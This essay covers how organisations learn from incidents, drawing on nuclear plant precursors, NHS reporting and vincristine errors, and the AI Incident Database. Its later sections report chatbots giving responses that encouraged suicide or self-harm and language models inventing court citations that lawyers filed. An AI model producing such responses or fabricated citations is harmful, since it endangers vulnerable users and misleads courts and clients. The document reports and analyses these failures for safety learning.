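Two events make up about three quarters of the first sum: a 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama, which began when an engineer used a candle to look for air leaks, and a 1978 instrument failure at Rancho Seco, a B&W plant in California. The close match between 0.9 and the one actual accident is partly luck, and the analysts who rated these events already knew about Three Mile Island. The later fall is more impressive, because the second period is almost eight times as long and the country had more reactors for most of it. But new equipment, stricter rules and the disappearance of early faults as plants aged must have contributed, and the sums don't distinguish their effects from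 those of shared reports.

The most recent event on the list also happened at Davis-Besse. In 2001, after inspectors found cracks in the reactor lids of other plants, the NRC asked operators of similar reactors to check theirs by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner persuaded the NRC to let it wait until February 2002. Workers then discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the lid's thick steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the reactor's pressure. The cracks at other plants had led to the inspection that found the hole, so learning across organisations probably prevented a serious accident. But the plant's staff had seen acid deposits on the lid for years without cleaning them off well enough to see the damage.

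### Blayais and Fukushima

Precursor analysis needs a model of how accidents unfold, so that the analyst can tell which further failures would have led to disaster. It also needs a technology that changes slowly enough for old events to remain relevant. Reactors meet both conditions fairly well. Most US plants have run for decades with the same basic design, and Hunter found no new ways for components to fail in the ten years to 2024. Advanced AI does not yet meet either condition.

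Even so, a model covers only the hazards its builders put into it. The NRC did not include earthquakes in all its plant models until December 2017, or high winds until 2020. Most models still leave out fires inside the plant, floods from burst pipes, or both, so analysts have to judge those risks separately.

Floods are especially dangerous because they can disable several backup systems at once. Suppose a plant has two emergency generators and each fails to start 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, both will fail 1 time in 10,000. Now suppose both generators are in the same basement, and in 1 of every 500 power cuts the storm that cut the power also floods the basement. The plant will then lose both generators at least 20 times as often as it would if the failures were independent.

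Something close to this happened in France on the night of 27 December 1999, when a storm drove water from the Gironde estuary over the dykes at the Blayais nuclear plant, north of Bordeaux. The water flooded underground rooms and disabled safety pumps at two of the four reactors, and the storm cut some of the power lines to the site. Core cooling kept working. The plant's owner, Électricité de France, had already concluded that the dykes needed raising but had postponed the work. After the flood, it strengthened the site and reviewed flood protection at its other nuclear plants, so reactors that had never flooded also benefited.

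Japan did not make comparable changes. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and its emergency generators started as designed. Less than an hour later a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the site, which stood 10 metres above the sea. The water disabled most of the generators and electrical equipment, and three reactor cores melted.

In 2008, engineers at the plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power, calculated that a tsunami of more than 15 metres was possible, but managers asked for further study instead of building defences. *Why Fukushima Was Preventable* (Acton and Hibbs, 2012) argues that the company and its regulator fell behind international practice, and contrasts them with European countries that improved flood protection after the storm at Blayais, in France. Blayais showed that one flood could defeat several safety systems together,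 though Japanese engineers could not have used it to work out the height of a Pacific tsunami. Waterproof rooms or a generator on higher ground would have helped whatever the height of the wave.

### Why people mistake near misses for successes

People can also learn the wrong lesson from a near miss. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) showed this in two experiments in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*. In the first, students and NASA staff and contractors rated the manager of a fictional spacecraft project, who cut corners under time pressure and made the same decisions in every version of the story. The mission succeeded in one version, failed in another, and in a third survived a fault only because of a lucky alignment with the sun. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both above the manager whose mission failed.

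In the second experiment, participants controlled a simulated Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive on or wait. A forecast gave a 95 percent chance of a severe sandstorm, and such a storm had a 40 percent chance of wrecking the rover's wheels. Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone the same failure data, but only one group also read a paragraph about the rover's earlier near misses. In *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2011), written with Peter Madsen, they report that about 75 percent of that group drove on, compared with 13 percent of the others.

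Dillon and Tinsley's explanation is that near misses make people feel safer even when the calculated risk stays the same. A participant could also reasonably have taken the rover's survival as a sign that the 40 percent figure was too high, but the first experiment supports Dillon and Tinsley, since its participants knew that luck had saved the mission and still gave its manager credit. Neither the story nor the game put anybody in danger, but pilots show a similar tendency when judging their own work. PsyPost's *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons* describes a study in which 142 pilots read about flights into doubtful weather and judged close calls much like safe flights.

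Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people became complacent when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, but took more precautions when they saw it as one that almost did. A precursor rating encourages the more cautious view because it measures how close an event came to an accident. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports on research at NASA in which people recognised more near misses when their leaders stressed safety and the importance of the project.

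### Are some accidents unavoidable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow drew a bleaker conclusion from Three Mile Island. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, small failures can combine in ways that neither designers nor operators foresee. Tight coupling means one failure quickly leads to the next, with little time or slack to intervene. Adding safety devices may not help, because each makes the system more complex. Perrow thought societies should give up nuclear power rather than hope to perfect it.

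Three Mile Island does not fit Perrow's theory well. Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist, pointed out in *Was Three Mile Island a "Normal Accident"?* (2001) that there had been ample warning. Kelly and Dunn had understood the combination of failures more than a year before the accident, even if it baffled the operators that morning. Perrow's argument is stronger for combinations that have never occurred in a milder form, and a list of precursors cannot show how many of those remain.

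In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan examined accidents and false alarms in the US nuclear weapons forces to understand why organisations fail to learn even when they have warnings. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, for instance, a guard in Minnesota mistook a bear for a saboteur, and a faulty alarm sent pilots in Wisconsin running to their nuclear-armed fighters. Sagan found that the causes of such events were often ambiguous, so officials could choose the explanation that suited them. They tended to blame junior staff rather than the system. People who feared blame left things out of their reports, and secrecy kept the lessons from other units.

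Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, had reached a more hopeful view by studying aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant. These organisations did dangerous work with very few accidents. They trained constantly, let junior staff halt an operation and treated small errors as signs of larger trouble. The Berkeley group did not claim that these habits make accidents impossible. Because the group chose organisations that already had good records, it is hard to tell how much of their success came from these habits and how much from luck.

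INPO is probably the best evidence that an industry can spread such habits deliberately, because it gave competing companies a financial reason to learn from each other's mistakes. The World Association of Nuclear Operators, founded in 1989 after Chernobyl, extended this approach to other countries through shared reports and visits from foreign experts. Its members included Tokyo Electric Power, which ran the Fukushima Daiichi plant when three of its reactors melted down in 2011.

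## Hospitals: millions of reports and a fatal injection error that kept recurring

Hospitals have far more failures to learn from than nuclear plants do. In 2000 an expert group estimated that England's National Health Service (NHS) harmed patients in about 850,000 hospital admissions a year, and that about half of these were avoidable. This was a rough estimate, scaled up from a London pilot study of 1,011 admissions, and similar studies in the United States and Australia implied totals from 300,000 to 1.4 million. Liam Donaldson, the government's Chief Medical Officer, chaired the group, and its members included the country's chief inspector of air accidents.

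### A national system on the aviation model

The group's report, the Department of Health's *An organisation with a memory* (2000), presented aviation as a model because airlines learned mostly from events that hurt nobody. For every fatal accident, aviation's reporting schemes received about 600 reports of lesser incidents. The NHS kept its records of failures in nearly 1,000 separate organisations and rarely collected reports of near misses. The group recommended a single national scheme, compulsory for staff and hospitals, under an independent body.

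The group also noted that aviation had had trouble searching its own reports for trends. In 1989 British Airways had 47 filing cabinets full of past investigations, and its safety manager recalled that searching them would have taken "an army of personnel".

The government set up the National Patient Safety Agency in 2001 to run the scheme, called the National Reporting and Learning System (NRLS). Staff reported incidents to their own hospital, whose software passed the reports on without the names of the patient or the reporter. National analysts therefore could not call reporters for more detail, unlike analysts at the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

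The National Audit Office's *A Safer Place for Patients* (2005) reported that the system started two years late. By the end of March 2005, the system had received 85,342 reports. NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and ambulance services, had recorded about 974,000 incidents and near misses on their own systems in the previous year. Most trusts had trouble translating their categories into the national ones. A separate anonymous form, meant for staff who were afraid to report locally, received 108 reports in its first seven months.

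Trusts complained to the auditors that information flowed only one way. The agency did not publish its first feedback report until July 2005. Almost every trust could name a change it had made to deal with a safety problem, but few shared their solutions with other trusts. The auditors also found no systematic checks that staff had put the changes into practice.

Reports then arrived much faster. Between November 2003 and May 2013 the system collected about nine million from England and Wales, or nearly a million a year, roughly ten times as many as the American aviation system receives. Yet a committee of MPs concluded that after a decade of safety initiatives the NHS had not collected evidence on whether patients were any safer (UK Parliament, *Health Committee publishes patient safety report*, 2009). Ministers replied that trusts now received far more feedback from national reporting (UK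 Government, *The Government Response to the Health Select Committee Report 'Patient Safety'*), but more feedback does not show that patients were safer.

The agency closed in 2012, and other NHS bodies took over the system. In 2024 the NHS finished replacing it with a service called Learn from Patient Safety Events.

### Vincristine: a danger doctors knew about from the start

Vincristine is a drug for leukaemia and lymphoma that doctors must inject into a vein. If they inject it into the fluid around the spinal cord instead (an intrathecal injection), it damages the nerves. Paralysis often spreads up the body, and many patients die within days. According to the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *High Risk Medication Alert*, 85 percent of reported cases were fatal.

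The mistake is easy to make because many of these patients also need another drug, usually methotrexate, injected into the spine during the same course of treatment. Hospitals supplied both drugs in syringes, and the standard syringe fitting connected to both spinal needles and lines into a vein.

*The quest to eliminate intrathecal vincristine errors*, by Noble and Donaldson, traces the error over 40 years and shows that the danger was known throughout. A dog had died from a similar injection by 1963. The first known human victim died in 1968, three days after the injection. In 1978 a case report described how doctors had confused the two drugs and recommended precautions. The World Health Organization (WHO) issued its first international warning in 1994 and reported that better labels had eliminated the error in the United States since 1991, but another American case occurred in 1995. Noble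 and Donaldson counted 58 known cases worldwide by 2007 and assumed that several more had gone unreported.

Manufacturers also printed warnings on the packaging. By 2000 the British data sheet for one brand had three boxed warnings, and each syringe prepared in advance had to come in a wrapper marked "Fatal if given intrathecally". Even so, the Department of Health counted 13 patients since 1985 whom doctors had killed or paralysed by injecting the wrong drug into the spine, 12 of them with vincristine or a closely related drug.

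The department's account of a boy's death in 1997 shows how staff could make this mistake despite the warnings:

- The boy was due to have both drugs at a specialist hospital, vincristine into a vein on the ward and methotrexate into the spine in the operating theatre. The cancer ward was full, so he went to a ward with no specialist cancer nurse.
- Somebody had let him eat before the anaesthetic, so staff moved the procedure from the morning to the afternoon.
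- A housekeeper brought both drugs to the ward together and told staff that both should go to the theatre. Hospital policy was to keep them apart at all times, but the staff on this ward did not know that.
- The doctor who was meant to give the spinal injection had the afternoon off and assumed that a colleague would take over. The two did not discuss it face to face.
- The senior cancer doctor could not leave another ward and told the anaesthetist to go ahead, without knowing that the vincristine was in the theatre too.
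- The anaesthetist, who had never given chemotherapy, injected methotrexate into the vein and vincristine into the spine. The boy died five days later.

Several people could have prevented this death, but each would have needed to know something that someone else in the hospital knew. The error is also so rare that Noble and Donaldson expected it to happen only once in any one institution. A hospital therefore depends entirely on lessons from elsewhere to avoid it.

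### The Nottingham death and the rules that followed

The expert group set a target of ending deaths and paralysis from wrong spinal injections by the end of 2001. Less than a year after it set the target, on 4 January 2001, a doctor at Queen's Medical Centre in Nottingham injected vincristine into the spine of Wayne Jowett, an 18-year-old with leukaemia, who later died. The doctor had been on the ward for five weeks and had given a spinal drug only once before. The supervising doctor had been in their current grade for three days. The vincristine and the drug intended for the spine had again arrived together, against hospital policy.

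Donald Berwick, an American doctor who ran the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, argued in *Not again!* (2001) that preventing such errors requires redesign rather than appeals to staff to be more careful.

Donaldson commissioned an independent investigation from Brian Toft, an expert on accidents who was not a doctor. In *External Inquiry into the adverse incident that occurred at Queen's Medical Centre*, Toft (2001) blamed the whole system around the injection rather than one person's carelessness, and listed more than 40 weaknesses in that system. He recommended better training, separate prescription charts for spinal drugs, checks that involved the patient and family, and a new spinal needle that ordinary syringes would not fit.

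In November 2001 the government issued national rules based on Toft's work. They were much stricter than earlier guidance, according to the Chief Medical Officer's *CMO Annual Report 2004*. For example, each hospital had to keep a register of staff it had certified as competent to handle spinal chemotherapy.

The deaths stopped, and according to *Identifying systems failures in the pathway to a catastrophic event* (Franklin, Panesar and Vincent, 2014), nobody had reported another such injection in the United Kingdom since 2001. Chance is an unlikely explanation. Twelve cases in 15 years is 0.8 a year, so at that rate about 5.6 more would be expected over the next seven years. If such errors occur at random, the probability of none in that time is e^−5.6, or about 0.4 percent. Under-reporting is also less of a worry here than with most errors, because sudden paralysis and death are hard to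 overlook.

This is a clear case of learning that prevented a recurrence nationwide, but the NRLS contributed little to it because the rules came out two years before it began collecting reports. The rules drew on one thorough independent investigation and a few published cases that doctors had known about for years.

Franklin and colleagues later searched the NRLS's nine million reports for mistakes with vincristine and related drugs in patients who were also receiving spinal injections, to see whether minor events could reveal remaining weak points. They found 38 reports, and no patient had been harmed. The database had recorded precursors of an accident that was no longer happening, but finding them depended on knowing what to look for.

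### Remembering a warning and changing the equipment

Labels, alerts and training can protect a patient only if the person holding the syringe remembers them at that moment, while a change in design still works when that person is tired, new or distracted. The Department of Health's report gave the example of word processors, which ask users whether to save a file because the designers knew that people would forget.

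The department cited an estimate that a 600-bed teaching hospital with 99.9 percent accuracy in prescribing, dispensing and giving drugs will still make 4,000 drug errors a year.

The simplest redesign for vincristine was to stop using syringes. A pharmacist dilutes the dose in a small bag of fluid, which then drips into a vein. Nobody can mistake the bag for the syringe of methotrexate, and emptying it through a spinal needle would be almost impossible. Some hospitals had tried larger syringes as a deterrent, but an Australian letter, *Preventing intrathecal administration of vincristine*, cites deaths involving 10 ml and 20 ml syringes. WHO recommended the bags in 2007, after a death in Hong Kong. In 2008, England's safety agency told hospitals to use 50 ml bags instead of syringes, according to Clinical Services Journal's *Fatalities prompt new guidance on chemotherapy drug*.

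The agency knew of no case of anyone injecting vincristine into the spine from a bag. This is encouraging but weak evidence that bags prevent the error, because the error was already rare and many hospitals still used syringes.

A stronger remedy is a spinal needle with its own type of connector, so that a syringe of vincristine will not fit. This remedy took much longer because engineers had to design a new connection system for every device used in spinal injections, and manufacturers saw little profit in it. Noble and Donaldson mention a report that Japan changed its syringe connectors less than a year after one patient died, so the delay elsewhere was not purely technical.

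The stricter procedures of 2001 probably brought the number of cases in Britain to zero, though the new equipment may well have kept it there. Britain had already gone seven years without a case when the agency recommended bags, and in 2010 Noble and Donaldson were still describing slow progress on the connectors. Officials later gave the connectors much of the credit for Britain's record, according to the BMJ's *Death of teenager from a drug error a decade ago*, but the dates do not fit that account well.

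Some of those procedures did more than remind people. A register of trained staff prevents an inexperienced doctor from giving the injection, whether or not that doctor has heard of vincristine. It works only if hospitals follow the rule, and many did not. In 2004, every hospital reported complying with the national guidance, but an independent review found that only half did.

Lessons that rely on memory can also fade quickly or fail to spread to other hospitals. The Department of Health described a patient who died after staff washed out her urinary tract with plain water instead of a special fluid. Officials sent details to all relevant hospitals, but within months a hospital 30 miles away nearly made the same mistake because the bags of different fluids looked identical from a distance.

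Advice can work very well in other circumstances. From December 1991 a British campaign told parents to put babies to sleep on their backs, and cot deaths halved. The department credited it with saving more than 3,000 lives by 1998. Parents repeated this simple action every night, so it could become a habit, whereas a junior doctor may be handling vincristine for the first time when a mistake is possible.

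Redesign still requires people to act on a lesson, but a hospital can decide once to buy safer equipment, whereas a warning has to work at every injection. Many hospitals were slow to make even that decision. *Inadvertent intrathecal vincristine administration causes fatalities* describes a 2012 survey of more than 350 cancer treatment sites in 13 countries. Most sites put prominent warnings on vincristine containers, but far fewer had adopted key safeguards that experts had been recommending for years.

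A design also protects only against the errors its designers had in mind. In 2007, vincristine contaminated drugs that a Chinese factory made for spinal injection, and the error was believed to have affected 193 patients. Doctors picked the correct syringe and injected the drug where it was meant to go, so neither a bag nor a special connector would have prevented the harm.

### Does reporting reduce harm?

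Success in preventing vincristine errors was easy to recognise because even a single case was unmistakable. The same expert group wanted the NHS to cut serious errors with prescribed drugs by 40 percent by 2005, but the National Audit Office found too little data to tell whether it had. Counting incident reports would not have shown this either. *Incident reporting systems* (Hewitt, Chreim and Forster, 2016) cites a Canadian comparison in which only 15 percent of the incidents that researchers found in patients' records also appeared in the reporting system.

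Researchers who want to know whether care has become safer therefore read samples of patients' records. For *Temporal Trends in Rates of Patient Harm Resulting from Medical Care*, Landrigan, Parry and colleagues (2010) had reviewers examine 2,341 admissions from 2002 to 2007 at ten hospitals in North Carolina, a state that had worked unusually hard on patient safety. The reviewers found 588 harms, about 25 per 100 admissions, and the rate did not fall significantly over the six years.

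A much larger American study, *Trends in Adverse Event Rates in Hospitalized Patients, 2010–2019* (Eldridge, Wang and colleagues, 2022), used the records of about 245,000 patients in more than 3,000 hospitals. Among heart attack patients, harmful events fell from 218 to 139 per 1,000 hospital stays. Rates also fell for patients with heart failure, pneumonia or major surgery, but not for the remaining patients.

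Hospitals were changing many other things at the same time, so neither Landrigan's result nor the later decline shows whether reporting worked.

Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey (2015) systematically reviewed 43 studies in *How Effective Are Incident-Reporting Systems for Improving Patient Safety?* Eight compared reporting with other ways of finding errors, and 35 examined its effects. They found some cases in which hospitals had changed a procedure because of reports, but little evidence that patients did better afterwards or that managers had dealt with deeper causes.

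Hospitals may get different results from incident reporting largely because they handle the reports differently. Hewitt and colleagues interviewed 85 staff in two parts of a Canadian teaching hospital that used the same reporting software. In general medicine, the reports were mostly about falls and drug errors that had already happened. Individual managers looked into them, and staff heard little back. In the maternity and newborn units, staff also reported near misses and poor communication, and a team from several professions investigated. The researchers could clearly trace changes to reports only in the maternity and newborn units. They did not measure harm to patients, so they could not show that the second approach made care safer.

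Koskiniemi, Syyrilä and colleagues surveyed 755 users of reporting software in two Finnish regions for *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software* (2025), and analysed written comments from 117 of them. Some said that nothing concrete changed after they reported an incident, that they never heard what had happened to their report, or that discussing the report led to blame. People with a complaint may have been more likely to comment, so the survey cannot establish how common these experiences are. But Koskiniemi and colleagues cite an earlier study in which, after managers had processed the reports, only 3 percent of incidents had a written recommendation on how to avoid a repeat.

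### Did health care copy the wrong part of aviation?

Carl Macrae, a British researcher who has studied safety in both airlines and hospitals, argues in *The problem with incident reporting* (2016) that health care copied aviation's practice of collecting incident reports but neglected the investigation and action that make them useful. As a result, hospitals collect too many reports and do too little with them.

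The English record largely supports this. National officials spent years working on software and categories for incident reports before they gave hospitals much feedback, while the vincristine deaths ended after an investigation of a single case. Aviation is an imperfect model too, since the FAA had years of data on close encounters near Washington before the 2025 collision and did not act on it.

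In *The Rise of Patient Safety-II* (2018), Carson-Stevens, Donaldson and Sheikh defend reporting while accepting much of the criticism. Donaldson had chaired the group that proposed the national system, so he had a stake in its reputation. The three agree that few hospitals have found reliable ways to turn lessons into lasting improvements, and that many of the stored reports have never been analysed. They blame a shortage of trained analysts and argue that better methods can still find patterns that no single hospital would see.

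Their own research group coded more than 60,000 reports from general practice, using the written descriptions as well as the tick-box categories. Another analysis of national reports found that about a third of the hospital deaths linked to safety problems involved poor care of patients whose condition was getting worse. One Welsh organisation used the group's methods to study errors with blood-thinning drugs, and recorded fewer complications and fewer discharge delays in a later improvement project. There was no comparison group, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement was due to the project.

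Their best-tested example is PINCER, a randomised trial in which pharmacists helped general practices to reduce dangerous prescribing. The trial succeeded, but the pharmacists used computers to search patients' records for risky prescriptions, so it is better evidence for retrospective search than for voluntary reports.

Gordon Schiff, an American doctor who once filed more error and drug-reaction reports than all the other physicians at his hospital combined, takes a position between the two. In *Sick Children Crying for Help* (2017), he laments that two decades of collecting reports have produced few measurable benefits. He still thinks analysts should read each report closely, ask how the same thing could happen elsewhere and redesign the work to prevent it.

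England has since moved in the direction Macrae wanted. In 2017 it set up a national body to investigate selected cases, much as air accident investigators do. In 2022 the NHS dropped its requirement to investigate every serious incident in the same way, so that hospitals could spend more time on the incidents they could learn most from.

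## The AI Incident Database and the invented citations that kept reaching courts

Hospitals and airlines can collect incident reports from their own staff. Most companies that build or use AI do not publish theirs, so the main public records of AI failures rely on the press. The best known is Sean McGregor's AI Incident Database, which dates from 2018. Invented citations in court filings have proved especially hard to stop. Since 2023, courts around the world have issued more than 2,000 decisions about filings containing AI-invented material, usually citations of cases that do not exist.

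### How editors build the database

McGregor worked first with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, and later through a new organisation, the Responsible AI Collaborative. Aviation was one model for the database. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) describes the CVE programme, a public list of known software vulnerabilities, as another.

Anyone can submit a published account of an AI failure to the AI Incident Database, and an editor decides whether to admit it. Its editorial guide defines an incident as an event involving an AI system that allegedly harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. Editors do not check every factual claim, so an entry may record an allegation that nobody has confirmed. A danger that has not yet led to an event counts as an "issue". McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) explain in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents,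 Issues, and Variants* that a backlog of such submissions had built up because they did not fit the definition of an incident.

Each incident has a number, and editors attach to it every report they accept about the same event. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that punctured a can of bear repellent in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey. One headline said that 54 workers had received treatment and another that 24 had gone to hospital, so a reader who saw them separately might take them for two accidents. Editors match reports by hand, which becomes slower as the database grows. Russo and colleagues built a tool that ranks existing incidents by how similar they are in meaning to a new report, so that an editor can start with the most likely matches.

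In March 2025, the AI Incident Database held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. By September 2026, incident numbers on its website had reached 1,697 and report numbers 7,977. This growth does not show how fast AI failures are increasing, partly because editors also add old cases. For example, one entry from September 2026 concerns a Kansas police lieutenant who used licence-plate readers to track his estranged wife, a case a local television station had reported in 2022.

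The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a similar database, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. It also draws on news reports but contains many more duplicates, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). The AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) sorts entries from the AI Incident Database by type of risk and harm.

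### What people have learned from it

Journalists, researchers and standards bodies have used the database. McGregor writes that the Guardian relied on the database's analysis to report that deepfake fraud had reached an "industrial scale". The OECD built its common framework for reporting AI incidents partly on the database's work, and that framework led to standards projects at ETSI, a European standards body, and at the International Organization for Standardization. Researchers have used small groups of entries to study software bugs, security threats and the monitoring of AI systems. Students in an undergraduate machine learning course that used the database came to see AI harms as more urgent.

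It is much harder to find a company that avoided a failure because somebody had looked up an earlier one. McGregor hoped that companies and governments would form a network to share incidents, but it had still not appeared by June 2026. Many companies collect complaints and bug reports, and McGregor suggests that their lawyers help turn these into new engineering requirements without adding to the company's legal risk. This could prevent a recurrence in the same company, but other companies would learn nothing. McGregor advises governments to start by collecting AI security incidents, because they already have established ways of sharing information about computer security.

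Press reports contain little technical detail, but *From Incidents to Insights* found that they contain a good deal about who responds and whom people hold responsible. Since 2023 the database's editors have tagged reports in which a developer or operator publicly responds to an incident. Of 163 tagged reports, only five were official responses that the organisation had volunteered. All five expressed an intention to learn, but none explained what the organisation had learned or would do differently. Many of the others described the reactions of victims, campaigners or legislators.

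Incidents were not more likely to draw a response when a company was clearly responsible. One organisation had both developed and deployed the system in about 45 percent of all incidents, but in only a third of those with tagged responses. Incidents in which neither the developer nor the deployer could be identified made up 9 percent of the database and 29 percent of those with tagged responses. Most of them involved deepfakes. For instance, when students at a New Jersey high school reportedly circulated fake nude images of their classmates in 2023, the press covered in detail how parents, the school, the police and lawmakers reacted.

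These patterns could help legislators see where victims have nowhere to go for help, but they come from a biased sample. Journalists favour surprising and controversial events, and almost all the reports are in English. A few editors submit a large share of the entries, so their interests affect what the database contains. Even so, the database records recurring failures. In March 2025 it included 41 incidents involving Tesla crashes and 44 involving scams, and nearly all of the scams used deepfakes.

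### Why raw counts mislead

A rising count is as hard to interpret for AI as it was for Norway's railways. Mengesha and colleagues explain that a raw count mixes three quantities, which amounts to this:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harm that gets recorded

If any one of the three doubles while the others stay the same, the count doubles, so a reader can't tell from the count alone which one changed.

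Mengesha and colleagues also object that analysts count different things under the same name and often treat missing data as a sign that no harm occurred. They propose defining one kind of harm precisely, estimating the harm and the amount of use separately for two periods, and comparing the trends. Any bias that stays the same in both periods then largely cancels out.

They tried this on American conversations in which people sought support from a chatbot about suicide or self-harm. The harm they counted was a response that encouraged these thoughts or failed to discourage them. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The OECD's monitor had eight and 77, but after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, only one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Estimates based on data about chatbot use gave a very different picture:

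| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% |

The number of harmful conversations rose by about two thirds because so many more people were using chatbots, even though the share of conversations that were harmful fell by almost half. These estimates are rough, because they apply OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every other chatbot. Mengesha and colleagues put the probability that use had risen while harm per use had fallen at only 59 percent. But a count of news stories could not have distinguished these two trends.

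### Mata v. Avianca and the cases that followed

Invented legal citations are a good test of whether a well-known failure stops recurring. In 2023, in a passenger's lawsuit against an airline, *Mata v. Avianca*, two New York lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Judge P. Kevin Castel sanctioned them and wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'", as Hicks (2026) recounts in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. AI researchers call such inventions hallucinations. Legal citations follow a standard format, so a language model can easily produce a convincing one for a case that does not exist.

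The lesson was simply to look up every case before citing it. The news also reached far more people than a database entry could. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, suspected at the time that the story would "inoculate" many lawyers against the same mistake, but he later called that assumption naive (Willison, 2025).

In April 2025 Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, began a database of court decisions about AI hallucinations. By 23 November 2026 it contained 2,334 cases, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. About 60 percent of them date from 2026, but the number of new cases fell during the year:

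| Quarter of 2026 | New cases |
|---|---|
| First | 462 |
| Second | 435 |
| Third | 376 |
| Fourth, to 23 November | 117 |

The total is certainly too low. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) points out that many hallucinations go unnoticed, that judges do not mention all the ones they know about, and that most decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings are hard to search. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* explains that the database also leaves out false citations that did not come from AI.

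Opinions differ on how serious the problem is. Charlotin thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered. American federal courts alone had about 633,000 civil cases pending in 2025. Matthew Lee, a barrister who keeps a list of confirmed and suspected cases in the United Kingdom, knew of two or three in February 2025 and had 100 entries by October 2026. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) admits having expected better technology to solve the problem by then.

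### Sanctions, rules and checking tools

Judges responded with warnings and fines, then imposed heavier penalties when these did not work. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) quotes one American judge who said in 2025 that "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct". UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* reports that the court in a Florida case awarded more than $85,000 in legal fees and referred the matter for disciplinary action.

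Some lawyers failed to learn even from their own mistakes. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana case in which a law clerk found invented quotations in a draft before the lawyer filed it. This was a near miss, but the lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct the errors and then filed the new version without reading it. The judge found seven false or misleading quotations, fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered a three-hour course on using AI. In a New York appeal, a lawyer's opening brief cited six cases that did not exist. After the other side noticed, the reply brief admitted "a serious error" but cited more invented cases. According to NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*, the lawyer's papers contained 23 fake citations in all.

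Courts and bar associations are also changing their rules. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that California requires its courts to adopt generative AI policies that address hallucinations. The State Bar of California has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. A proposal in Texas would make anyone who signs a filing vouch that its citations and quotations are not fabricated.

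Checking has become easier too. The Free Law Project, a non-profit, offers free tools that compare citations with real court records. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson tested how well AI models can do the checking. They planted errors in excerpts from real briefs, added some false case summaries written by AI, and let the models search legal databases. The best system, which used OpenAI's GPT-5, caught 84 percent of the errors, including every citation of a non-existent case. However, its published scores imply that roughly six in ten of its warnings were wrong. It was weakest on wrong page numbers, largely because free databases often leave out the official ones.

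Fines and warnings, like the labels on vincristine, depend on people remembering them. An automatic citation check would protect even people who have never heard of *Mata v. Avianca*, and the most blatant error, a case that does not exist, is the easiest for software to catch. Liu and colleagues recommend that AI companies build such a check into their free chatbots, and that courts consider screening documents when people file them.

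### Why more cases do not prove that nobody learned

Far more people use AI for legal work now than in 2023. Stanford researchers looked for signs of AI writing in complaints, the documents that open lawsuits, from four state courts. In Santa Clara County, California, the share with such signs rose from almost zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*. The exact figure is uncertain, since one detector flagged anywhere from 10 to 98 percent of the same complaints depending on its settings. To calibrate their method for measuring AI use, the researchers used filings from Charlotin's database as known examples of AI writing.

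Detection has probably also improved, which by itself raises the count. Before ChatGPT, a judge had little reason to suspect that a case cited in a brief did not exist. Judges and opposing lawyers now know to check, and Charlotin uses automated tools to help find and sort the decisions.

New users who have not learned the lesson also keep arriving. Suppose that every year 1,000 people use a chatbot to write a court filing for the first time, and each cites one invented case, learns from the mistake, and never repeats it. Courts would still receive 1,000 invented citations a year, and twice as many if the number of new users doubled.

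The real cases fit this pattern to some extent. Most cases in Charlotin's database involve people without lawyers, and Lee puts their share of the British entries at 64 percent. These people may never have heard of the problem, and many will go to court only once. Liu and colleagues found that courts' guides for people without lawyers do not mention AI hallucinations, and cite New Jersey's December 2024 guide as an example. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society examined 114 cases involving lawyers and found that the lawyers overwhelmingly worked alone or in small firms. A large firm can make a rule for everyone who works there, but a person working alone has to learn the lesson separately.

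The fall in new cases during 2026 is equally hard to interpret. If AI use kept growing and courts became no worse at spotting errors, the number of false citations per AI-assisted filing must have fallen. That would be real progress, though not necessarily because people had become more careful. Charlotin attributes most of it to better AI models and tools.

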